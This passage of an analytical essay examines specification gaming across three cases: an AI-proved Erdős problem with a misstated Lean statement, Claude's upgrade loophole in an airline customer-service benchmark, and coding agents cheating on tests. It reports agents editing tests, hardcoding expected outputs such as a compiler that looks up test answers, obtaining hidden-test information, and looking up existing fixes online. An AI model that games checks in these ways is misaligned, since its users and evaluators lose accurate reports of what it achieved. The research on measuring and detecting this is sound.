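The guarantee depends on some precautions. Lean has a placeholder for a missing proof, "sorry", and a shortcut, "native_decide", that relies on the result of running compiled code. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that disallowing the shortcut removed 35 accepted proofs from nine runs of one prover. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, bans both. It also uses separate tools to catch models that pass the kernel's check by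 changing definitions the statement relies on. That would be cheating in the ordinary sense, and Aristotle didn't need to do it.

Even a perfect kernel can't check whether the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. One entry in the collection defined a polynomial with only odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of every power of *x* to be odd. But Lean treats the coefficients above the highest power as 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials would have been true, because no counterexample could exist.

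The maintainers have fixed 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. In 252 cases the mistake was made in translating the source into Lean. In 23 the source left out a convention that experts take for granted, and in 16 the source was wrong.

Problem 124 belongs with those 16 if Erdős meant the harder version in 1997. Its Lean statement also mistakenly included an extra condition, which could have made the problem easier still. But Aristotle's proof didn't use the condition, so it also proves the statement without it.

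### The verdict under three intended outcomes

Lean accepted the proof, so the measured proxy was satisfied. Whether this was gaming depends on which outcome people wanted.

If the goal was to prove the posted statement, Aristotle succeeded. The statement only required a proof for sufficiently large whole numbers, but Aristotle's argument covers every positive whole number.

One possible goal is to settle the question Erdős asked. If that means the 1996 question, the result is gaming, because the proof satisfied the checker without settling it. If it means the question he wrote in 1997, the result is a success. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation.

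The wording somewhat supports Bloom's suggestion. A mathematician who asks only about sufficiently large numbers presumably expects exceptions among the small ones, and the easier version has none. But Bloom points out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Google DeepMind's page also credits that paper with proving the easier version for the bases 3, 4 and 7. If the page describes the result accurately, the authors probably didn't know that a few lines would prove it for every permitted set of bases. Erdős died before the 1997 collections came out, so their readers couldn't ask him what he meant.

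The proof only just meets the standard of adding to mathematical knowledge. It answered a question the site listed as open, and it showed that the difficulty lies in doing without the number 1. But Bloom put the problem at the level of a mathematical competition and wouldn't have been surprised if it had already appeared in one. He hadn't tried to solve it before posting it, and he doubted that anyone else had seriously thought about it.

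*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI efforts, one using GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, independently found the same simple counterexample to another Erdős problem, number 397. People then discovered that the problem was a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The counterexample settles the intended question but adds almost nothing to what mathematicians knew, so the proxy-outcome test's verdict depends on the goal. If the goal was new knowledge, the test classifies this correct answer as gaming.

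Calling this "gaming" is no criticism of Aristotle, Harmonic's system, which didn't alter the statement of problem 124 or exploit a bug in Lean. The word usually implies wrongdoing, but here it describes how the proof relates to the harder question. The test doesn't take the solver's behavior into account, so a result can count as gaming when the system didn't cheat, or as a success when it tried to cheat and happened to get the right answer.

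### How often it happens

Feng and colleagues give the clearest count of correct answers to the wrong question. In December 2025 they gave 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini. Aletheia's own checks left 212 possible solutions. Human mathematicians could mark 200 of these as right or wrong:

| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
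| Correct, but for a question Erdős didn't mean | 50 |
| Correct, for the intended question | 13 |

So 79 percent of the technically correct solutions did not solve the intended problem. Of the other 13, eight were already in the literature and five seemed to be new. Feng and colleagues had earlier counted nine as new, and they describe five as an upper bound.

Unlike problem 124, most of the 50 came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains which meaning it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations. Others came from copying errors or omissions, either on the site or in what Erdős wrote.

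Problem 75 shows that a misstated problem isn't always easy. The site copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős, who had left out a limit on the size of a graph. Aletheia correctly solved the posted version, which Feng and colleagues still considered non-trivial.

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, summarises the record up to 30 June 2026. On 57 problems, AI worked with little human involvement and nobody had identified a comparable earlier result. On another 24, people later found comparable literature, and on 77, people had used AI to search the literature. These categories overlap and include partial and incorrect results, so the counts don't give a success rate.

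The survey's summary has no category for misstated problems. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, another public record, has one called "technicality", for solutions that address the statement but not the intended problem. It has a separate label for known results.

Formal statements can also be too hard. *Formal Conjectures* audited a fixed set of 100 statements used to compare AI systems. Half were research problems already solved, and the rest were simpler supporting statements. The audit found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven differed only slightly and were no easier than intended, four were impossible to prove as written, and only three were weaker than they should have been. A prover that fails on one of the four might be able to prove what the mathematician meant. It would still be an honest failure under the test, but the fault would be in the statement.

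### Whose job is it to notice?

Krakovna and colleagues blame specification gaming wholly on whoever wrote the specification, and this view is most convincing in formal mathematics. People write a statement in Lean so that a solver doesn't have to guess what they mean. A prover that outputs only proofs can't flag a question that looks odd. Aletheia was even less able to detect some of its mistakes, because it lacked the definitions that any visitor to Bloom's site could read.

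Asking a solver to follow the intention instead of the text is also risky. The solver could guess the intention wrongly and prove something nobody asked for, and we would lose the certainty that makes Lean useful.

The opposing view is that a good solver proves what it was given and reports anything suspicious. A human mathematician who found a half-page solution to a problem that had been open for decades would probably go back to the original papers. *Formal Conjectures* calls the detection of flawed statements "itself a valuable reasoning signal", and before accepting a new statement its maintainers already run provers on it to find mistakes. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* lists eight results on targets from the collection and identifies the two that its prover, h1, obtained after somebody had corrected the statements.

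But a short proof alone doesn't justify suspicion. Bloom points out that many problems on his site may have stayed open only because nobody had looked at them for decades. If a solver flagged every short proof, experts would spend much of their time on false alarms.

A more useful report would list the conditions that the proof did not need. For problem 124, these were the restriction to sufficiently large numbers and the extra condition in the Lean statement. Both were worth checking, though an unneeded condition may be harmless. Aristotle could have reported them without any information about Erdős or the 1996 paper.

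On balance, the writer is responsible for the mistake, and a solver that can point it out should do so. A prover that can't isn't cheating. The people who announce the result have a stronger duty to check, because the kernel's approval shows only that Aristotle proved the Lean statement, not that it solved an Erdős problem. Within an hour of the first post in Nguyễn's thread, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked that, "before everyone goes crazy", somebody who knew the Erdős problems confirm the statement and somebody make sure the solution wasn't already in the literature.

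People did more of this work for problem 728, which *Formal Conjectures* gives as an example of a mathematical error in the source. Users of Bloom's site reconstructed what Erdős had probably meant and gave feedback on an initial AI attempt. In January 2026 Tao wrote that AI had then solved the problem more or less autonomously and "in the spirit of the problem", and that no earlier solution was known. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics so that people can read what it established.

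## The airline agent that helped the passenger and failed the benchmark

Lean accepted Aristotle's proof even though Erdős may have meant a different question. A measure can also fail in the opposite way, by rejecting a result that people wanted. The AI company Anthropic described a possible example in November 2025, when it released its language model Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a test in which the model played a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. A distressed passenger with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later than booked. The airline didn't allow changes to basic economy flights, and the correct response in the benchmark's answer key was to refuse. Claude worked out that the policy allowed cabin upgrades on every ticket and flight changes in the higher cabins, so it could upgrade the passenger first and then change the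 flights. The benchmark scored this solution as a failure.

### A policy with two loopholes

The scenario comes from τ²-bench ("tau-squared bench"), a set of customer-service tests from the company Sierra. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, describe 50 airline tasks that share a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the passenger. The agent can look up and change bookings, and its instructions tell it to be helpful and always follow a written policy. Four of the rules matter here:

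- The agent can't change the flights on a basic economy ticket.
- It can change the flights on other tickets, as long as the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same.
- It can change the cabin on any ticket, including basic economy, "without changing the flights". The passenger pays the difference if the new cabin costs more and gets a refund if it costs less.
- It can cancel a booking made in the last 24 hours, a business-class booking, a flight that the airline has cancelled, or a booking with insurance that covers the passenger's reason.

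Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its report on tests of the model, describes two ways around the first rule. One is the upgrade, after which the agent can move the passenger back to the cheaper cabin. The other is to cancel the ticket and book a new one for the dates the passenger wants, on the grounds that this isn't a modification.

The policy lets a passenger who booked yesterday cancel for any reason, and nothing in it stops her from buying another ticket, so cancelling is hardly a loophole for her. Cancelling an older booking that meets none of the other conditions would break the rules, but the booking software would allow it because it doesn't check whether the conditions are met. Anthropic reports that the model stayed within the letter of the policy, so the bookings it cancelled presumably met one of the conditions.

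Whether the upgrade follows the letter of the rule depends on how you read "without changing the flights". It could mean that passengers may change cabin even if they can't change flights. It could also mean that only passengers who keep their flights may change cabin, in which case upgrading in order to change flights arguably breaks the rule. Anthropic takes the first reading, as the model did in its written reasoning.

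### How the benchmark scores a conversation

According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which uses τ²-bench to evaluate service agents, an airline conversation has to pass two checks. The booking database must be in the correct state afterwards, and the agent must have given the passenger the necessary information. In a version that the UK AI Security Institute publishes, a language model also judges whether the agent met goals written in ordinary English.

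When the answer key calls for a refusal, the database should end up as it began. Claude's solution changes the cabin and flights and adds a payment, so it fails. It would fail even if the passenger later moved back to basic economy, because the flights would still be different. An agent that ignored the policy and changed the basic economy flights directly would fail the same check, so the score doesn't distinguish reading the rules carefully from breaking them.

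The database check can also pass an agent that has understood nothing. An agent that refuses every request leaves the database unchanged, much as a robot arm sometimes earned the full reward for pushing a block while sitting idle. The database would also have stayed the same if Claude had offered the upgrade and the simulated passenger had declined to pay for it, so the result would have depended on the passenger's budget rather than on how Claude interpreted the policy.

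The designers could accept several different final databases, but only if they knew about the extra solutions. Barres and colleagues simulated each task and reviewed the simulation for faults, including "non-unique solutions", but they evidently missed the upgrade. This was probably because the agents in their simulations didn't find it. The trial runs that the developers of *dm_control* used to find cheats were also limited to what the agents found.

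### How many failures were really successes

Anthropic corrected the airline tasks and tested its models on both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

Opus 4.5 looks no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks but is ten points ahead on the corrected ones. These scores don't show how often Opus 4.5 failed because of a loophole, since the corrections also fixed other mistakes in the tasks and their grading, and Anthropic doesn't report how many conversations involved either loophole. The older Opus 4.1 gained almost as much from the corrections, which suggests that the other mistakes mattered a good deal. Anthropic was also correcting a test of its own product, although it sent the corrections to the benchmark's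 developers.

Mistakes of this sort were common in the benchmark's first version, τ-bench. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline section lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. Princeton HAL found that some answer keys contradict the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel. An agent that obeys the policy fails such a task. Almost anyone would call this an unscored success, like a correct program that fails a faulty software test, because the policy makes clear what the airline wanted.

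Barres and colleagues revised the airline tasks for τ²-bench, and Sierra says on its *τ-Bench* page that the next version, τ³-bench, has more than 75 further fixes. Anthropic recommends against using the airline section of τ²-bench to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

### The passenger, the airline and the benchmark's author

The upgrade case is harder because three parties have an interest in the result, and they may not want the same thing.

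The passenger wanted to fly two days later, and Claude's plan lets him do that at extra cost. The policy requires the agent to list the details and get explicit agreement before it changes a booking, so he would know what he was paying for. The plan meets his goal, but the benchmark doesn't count it as a success.

The airline's goal is unclear because its policy gives no reason for the rule. It may want to protect its revenue by making people who need flexibility buy a more expensive ticket. A passenger who upgrades does that. Or it may want to block changes altogether, perhaps to predict who will be on each flight, and the upgrade defeats that purpose.

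If the airline cares about revenue, the verdict depends on whether the passenger keeps the upgrade. Suppose basic economy costs $100 and economy $180 on both the old and new flights. The passenger pays $80 to upgrade, changes flights at no extra cost, moves back to basic economy and gets the $80 back. He has changed a basic economy flight for free, and the airline has earned nothing for the flexibility.

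The benchmark's author wanted to measure whether agents obey the policy. If obeying means following the policy's wording, Claude obeyed and the score was wrong. If it means refusing whatever the airline was trying to prevent, the score may have been right. We can't tell from the answer key which was intended, since the author may have considered the upgrade and rejected it, or may never have thought of it. Anthropic assumes that nobody anticipated it.

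None of these goals makes the upgrade gaming as long as the proxy is the benchmark score, because the score was a failure. If the outcome failed too, the case is an honest failure. But an airline that used such an agent wouldn't have a benchmark score for each conversation. It would have its written policy, and an agent can comply with the wording of a policy while defeating its purpose. The verdicts under both proxies are:

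| What the party wanted | Proxy: benchmark score | Proxy: wording of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger: new flights | Unscored success | Unexpected success |
| Airline: revenue, and the passenger keeps the upgrade | Unscored success | Unexpected success |
| Airline: revenue, and the passenger moves back down | Honest failure | Gaming |
| Airline: no changes to basic economy tickets | Honest failure | Gaming |
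| Benchmark's author: an agent that keeps to the wording | Unscored success | Unexpected success |

People who call the upgrade specification gaming are therefore probably thinking of the policy, while people who call the benchmark unfair are thinking of the score, so the two groups could agree about everything Claude did.

### Clever service or reward hacking

Anthropic's announcement calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", while the system card calls it a route to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". The card defines reward hacking as finding workarounds that technically satisfy a task's requirements but not its full intended spirit. If the card is right about the policy's purpose, the upgrade fits that definition, though the card doesn't apply the term to it. The announcement says that clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking "in other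 contexts", but doesn't explain what makes this context different.

In *Claude Opus 4.5*, his review of the model's system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the agent's behaviour "feels like munchkining rather than reward hacking". In role-playing games, a munchkin is a player who uses the rules to gain every possible advantage. Mowshowitz considers the behaviour aligned unless the agent has instructions to obey the spirit of the rules or to maximise short-term profit. He would expect a human agent to do the same, and reports that human agents have done it for him. He says an airline that dislikes the result should "fix the rule".

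His experience is some evidence that real airlines tolerate the practice, and an airline that tolerates it probably isn't trying to block every change. But an airline loses little money when only a few helpful employees know the trick. If a software agent finds it and offers it to every passenger, the restriction on basic economy tickets more or less disappears, and passengers have little reason to pay more for a flexible ticket.

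Mowshowitz also asked several language models the question. Opus 4.5 described it as difficult but leaned towards helping the passenger. The answers from Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 favoured the airline, Gemini's most firmly. He doesn't give his prompts or say how often he asked, and a model's answer about a case may not match what it would do as the agent. The answers do suggest that a refusal seemed natural to some models as well as to the benchmark's author.

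Anthropic thinks empathy for the passengers appeared to drive the behaviour. When a simulated passenger had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking". The agent's instructions to be helpful and to follow the policy could also explain the behaviour. A refusal satisfies only the second instruction, while the upgrade satisfies both if only the policy's wording counts. Both explanations could be true, and Anthropic doesn't report an experiment that would distinguish them.

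### Adding the purpose to the policy

Anthropic then made the policy more explicit, specifying that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification, not just direct modification, and the model stopped using the loopholes. The system card doesn't include the exact wording or the number of conversations, so it's hard to tell how reliable the remedy is. But the result is evidence against the idea that the model would help passengers whatever the airline wanted. The model followed the airline's wishes as far as the policy stated them, both before and after the change.

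The new text told the agent what the airline intended, and it also widened the ban from one method to all methods. The wider ban might have worked just as well without any mention of intent. So although the experiment seems to support giving an agent the purpose of a rule as well as the rule, it doesn't quite establish that doing so helps.

A better test would give the agent only the reason for the policy, such as that basic economy is cheap because its passengers give up flexibility. An agent that reasoned well from this would offer the upgrade, since the passenger pays for the flexibility, but would refuse to move him back down afterwards. Anthropic's wording forbids both the upgrade and the move back down. If the airline was only protecting its revenue, the new policy costs it a sale and leaves the passenger on the wrong flight.

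A policy's stated purpose can also conflict with its other rules. A passenger who booked a basic economy ticket this morning is entitled to cancel it, and she may want to cancel so she can book a later flight. If the stated purpose is to prevent every way of changing flights, the agent has to decide whether that purpose overrides her right to cancel. The policy's writer has to settle this in advance, which requires knowing what the restriction is for.

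The result also does not show that stating the intent will always be enough. The same system card describes coding tasks that Anthropic deliberately made impossible, so that the model could only give up or cheat. With minimal instructions, Opus 4.5 cheated on 55 percent of them. When the prompt told it not to write its solution around the tests and to report any unreasonable task, it still cheated on 35 percent. Complying was easier for the airline agent, which could complete its task by refusing, while the coding agent had to leave its task unsolved.

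## Coding agents that pass the tests

Claude could cheat on Anthropic's impossible coding tasks because a program can pass its tests without doing the requested task. Each test checks one input, and programmers can't try every input, so they use a limited set of tests as a proxy for working software.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. One concerns a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A SymPy function that should find the solutions of *xⁿ* = *a* modulo *p* left out the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The person who reported the bug gave the example *a* = 289, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17.

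There are at least three ways to state what people want from an agent that works on this fault:

- *The visible tests pass.* If the agent can see only one test, and it uses the reported example, a program that returns 0 for exactly those three numbers is enough.
- *The fault is fixed.* The function has to include 0 whenever *a* is a multiple of *p*.
- *A maintainer would accept the change.* Maintainers, the people who look after a project, also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else.

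The first statement only restates the proxy, so nothing counts as gaming under it. The program that recognises one example counts as gaming under the other two. A correct but untidy repair counts as gaming only under the third, though few people would call it that.

### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions, and told the agents to follow the descriptions. A correct program should fail these tests, so *ImpossibleBench* counts every pass as cheating.

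They made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, one test has a wrong expected value. In the "conflicting" version, the same test appears with two different expected values, so no ordinary program can pass. Of the tasks, 349 came from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. Agents could read and edit the tests but were instructed not to edit them. They could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed.

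GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the eight models passed 38 percent on average. Changes to the instructions made a large difference for some of them:

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict, with a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |
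| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | Much smaller effect |

The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing programs that recognised a test and handled it differently. More capable models generally gamed more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 gamed less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also gamed more often when the original task was easy, which fits the idea that an agent has to understand a task fairly well before it can game it.

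### Could the tests be the real instruction?

An agent might reasonably treat the tests as the true instruction, since descriptions are often vague and a test has to be exact. For example, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem whose tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. An agent that learned the name from the tests would be closer to what the project's developers wanted.

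Zhong and colleagues' own results partly support this objection. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks, evidently because the tests contained useful information.

Stricter instructions also reduced cheating. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the loosest instructions told the agent to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which is impossible. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 percent of the time, and they still did so when the researchers removed the request to pass the tests. The strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the description, and not to shape the code to fit the test. With these instructions, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent.

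So GPT-5 mostly followed the description on these short problems once it knew which took priority. The objection is weaker for the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time under similarly strict instructions. It is weaker still for conflicting tests, because two contradictory tests can't both express what the user wants.

However, the strict instructions told the agent to stop, while the set-up made it continue for a fixed number of turns and kept reporting failed tests. An agent could have taken this as a request to try again. When the researchers let the agent end the task by asking for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent. Much of the cheating seems to have happened because the agent had no acceptable way to give up.

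Counting every pass as cheating also has a small flaw. The researchers kept a changed SWE-bench task only if the project's original repair failed the altered test, but the task description may still have allowed the new expected value. If the description doesn't specify an error message's wording, for example, an agent that uses the wording in the altered test hasn't contradicted it. The conflicting version avoids this problem, so its 54 percent is better evidence than the one-off version's 76 percent.

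As with Aristotle's proof, the verdict doesn't depend on whether the agent meant to cheat. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified a wrong program by citing compatibility with older software. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, had to decide how to count such behaviour when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person needs, not how long the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

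GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR's estimate depended on what it did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

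METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The upper limit for the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

An invented example shows how classification alone can produce such a spread. Suppose a model attempts ten 2-hour tasks and ten 16-hour tasks. On the short tasks, it succeeds honestly eight times, cheats once and fails once. On the long tasks, it succeeds honestly three times, cheats five times and fails twice. We then fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of task length and find where it crosses 50 percent.

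| Treatment of cheating runs | Success on 2-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 hours |
| Discard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 5 | 26 hours |
| Count as successes | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 560 hours |

The model did the same things in all three rows. When cheating counts as success, its success rate falls only from 90 to 80 percent as the tasks get eight times longer, so the curve reaches 50 percent at a length far beyond the longest task. METR distrusts the 270-hour figure because it relies on a similar extrapolation. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

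Each way of handling a cheating run also makes an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure is right for measuring how often the model completes tasks as asked, but the model may have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success assumes the model always could have. Discarding it assumes the remaining runs are representative, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck.

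METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. A run can meet this definition even if the final program works. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer, and a program written with that help might work perfectly. Such a run would be an unexpected success if people wanted only a working program, but METR wanted to measure how well the model solves problems, and for that purpose the run was gaming.

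METR believed, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, but METR says their review didn't change any of its conclusions.

### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is, as the airline benchmark may have done. OpenAI checked for this in February 2026 by auditing 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found.

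At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or description. OpenAI puts most of them in two groups:

- *Narrow tests*, in 35.5 percent of the problems, require details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one case the tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions. A program that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests even start.
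- *Wide tests*, in 18.8 percent, check for work that nobody asked the agent to do. The SymPy fault is one of these. The original developers fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three, but the agent's description mentions only the missing 0.

The other 5.1 percent had various problems. An agent that fixed the missing 0 correctly but failed the tests for the other two faults would be an unscored success. Our three statements of the outcome therefore don't form a simple scale from loose to strict, since a program can fix the described fault without passing the tests.

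The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that o3 found hard, and flawed tests are one reason a problem is hard. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full 500. That is still higher than an earlier estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, which was confident that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark was flawed.

METR (2026) found far fewer wrongly rejected programs in a separate study in March. Project maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid changes for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's result. METR didn't select problems for being hard, and it checked whether particular failed programs were good. OpenAI checked whether the tests were fair, and an unfair test can still reject a program that deserves to fail.

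Flawed tests also make high scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In the problem with the "edit_only" parameter, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the project's release notes. The program may have been just what the project wanted, so the repair could be a success and still be weak evidence of the model's ability.

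OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Scores on the public part of that benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it for similar flaws.

### Training rewards and tasks in a prompt

The robot arm that flipped a brick and the coding agent that edits a test both satisfy a proxy without achieving what somebody wanted. But the arm's proxy was the reward that trained it, while the agent may never have received a reward for passing that test. The online essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that people should keep these cases apart:

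| | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Task gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The reward used in training | A measure the model knows about, such as tests in its prompt |
| Whose intention counts | The developer's | The user's |
| Does training have to reward the behaviour? | Yes | No |

A model can both exploit its training reward and game the tasks users give it. If developers reward it for passing tests that it can edit, it may learn to edit tests and then do the same for users. But each can also happen without the other. A chatbot that learns to flatter people because flattery earned reward is exploiting its training reward, even though no user has given it a task with a score. Training on documents about reward hacking can make a model game its tasks without any faulty reward. The essay also mentions speculation that well-designed rewards taught models a general persistence that turns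 into gaming when a task is too hard.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, draw much the same line between training and what they call "userspace", but emphasise that in both, what somebody specified differs from what they meant. The proxy-outcome test therefore covers both, as long as we say whose proxy and whose intention we are using, because the same program can get different verdicts. If a user asks an agent to make the tests pass by any means, editing the tests may be what the user wants, but the agent's developers may still regret having trained it to do so.

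The distinction matters most for explaining task gaming and fixing it. *ImpossibleBench* and METR's evaluation both tested finished models, so they provide evidence of task gaming but can't establish its cause. If the cause is a faulty training reward, developers can repair the training tasks. If it is something like excessive persistence, the essay suggests making models more likely to report that they can't complete a task. The large effect of letting GPT-5 stop is at least consistent with that idea.

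The two kinds would be hard to separate in a model that cared about reward for its own sake, because the model could treat training as a task to game. The essay's author knows of no such model so far.

### Checking the program another way

As independent checks on programs that pass their tests, researchers have used hidden tests, human reviewers and stricter evaluation settings.

Hidden tests are the cheapest to repeat. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check combinations of the same features. The measure of reward hacking is

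Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the hidden pass rates varied widely. Across runs, the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden pass rates rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent wrote a version that looked up the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a stored table. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the version with the higher visible score.

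Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked alone but not together. One database program, for example, passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues include such failures in their measure of reward hacking, though they say the agent didn't cause them deliberately. *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines reward hacking more narrowly and doesn't count a program just because it passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones. Its monitor checks for signs such as values copied from the visible tests.

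This difference in definitions may explain why the benchmarks seem to give conflicting results for capable models. Stronger models generally gamed *ImpossibleBench* more, but they had smaller gaps on *SpecBench*, where much of the gap comes from the difficulty of making a large program work as a whole. The broken database also counts as gaming under the proxy-outcome test.

Showing agents more of the tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests for combinations of features, the database task's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler task's gap grew by 25 points. Hidden tests also can't check everything, and they can be unfair. Hiding SWE-bench Verified's tests from the agent didn't prevent the flaws OpenAI found.

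Human reviewers can judge the third outcome, whether a maintainer would accept the change. In its March study, METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes, along with human-written ones, without knowing which were which. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR needed the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, all of which the projects had accepted years before.

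Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the fault or broke other code. Others were just badly written, and calling those gaming would be misleading. None of the agents was newer than late 2025, and they had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

A third method is to run the same tests in a setting that removes known loopholes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained models using an evaluator that could be exploited and kept a stricter one for auditing. Because the strict evaluator never affected the reward, training couldn't teach the models to exploit it.

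*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for Cursor, a coding tool company, applied the idea to finished models. On SWE-bench Pro, 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions came from finding the existing fix, usually on the public web. After Jain's team restricted internet access and removed the project's history, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

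That fall is much smaller than 63 percent of the successes, which would be about 55 points. By rough arithmetic, the model could still solve about three-quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up, though it may have remembered some fixes from training. If GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was similar, counting all of it as failure would understate what that model can do.

Many users would also want the model to look up an existing repair, so doing so is gaming only if the goal is to measure whether the model can work out the repair itself. The stricter setting can also block legitimate help, such as the online documentation that programmers normally read. Jain adds that the size of the drop depends on the prompts, and that SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the future project history that some agents had used. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but its own model,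 Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent, a larger drop than Opus 4.8's.
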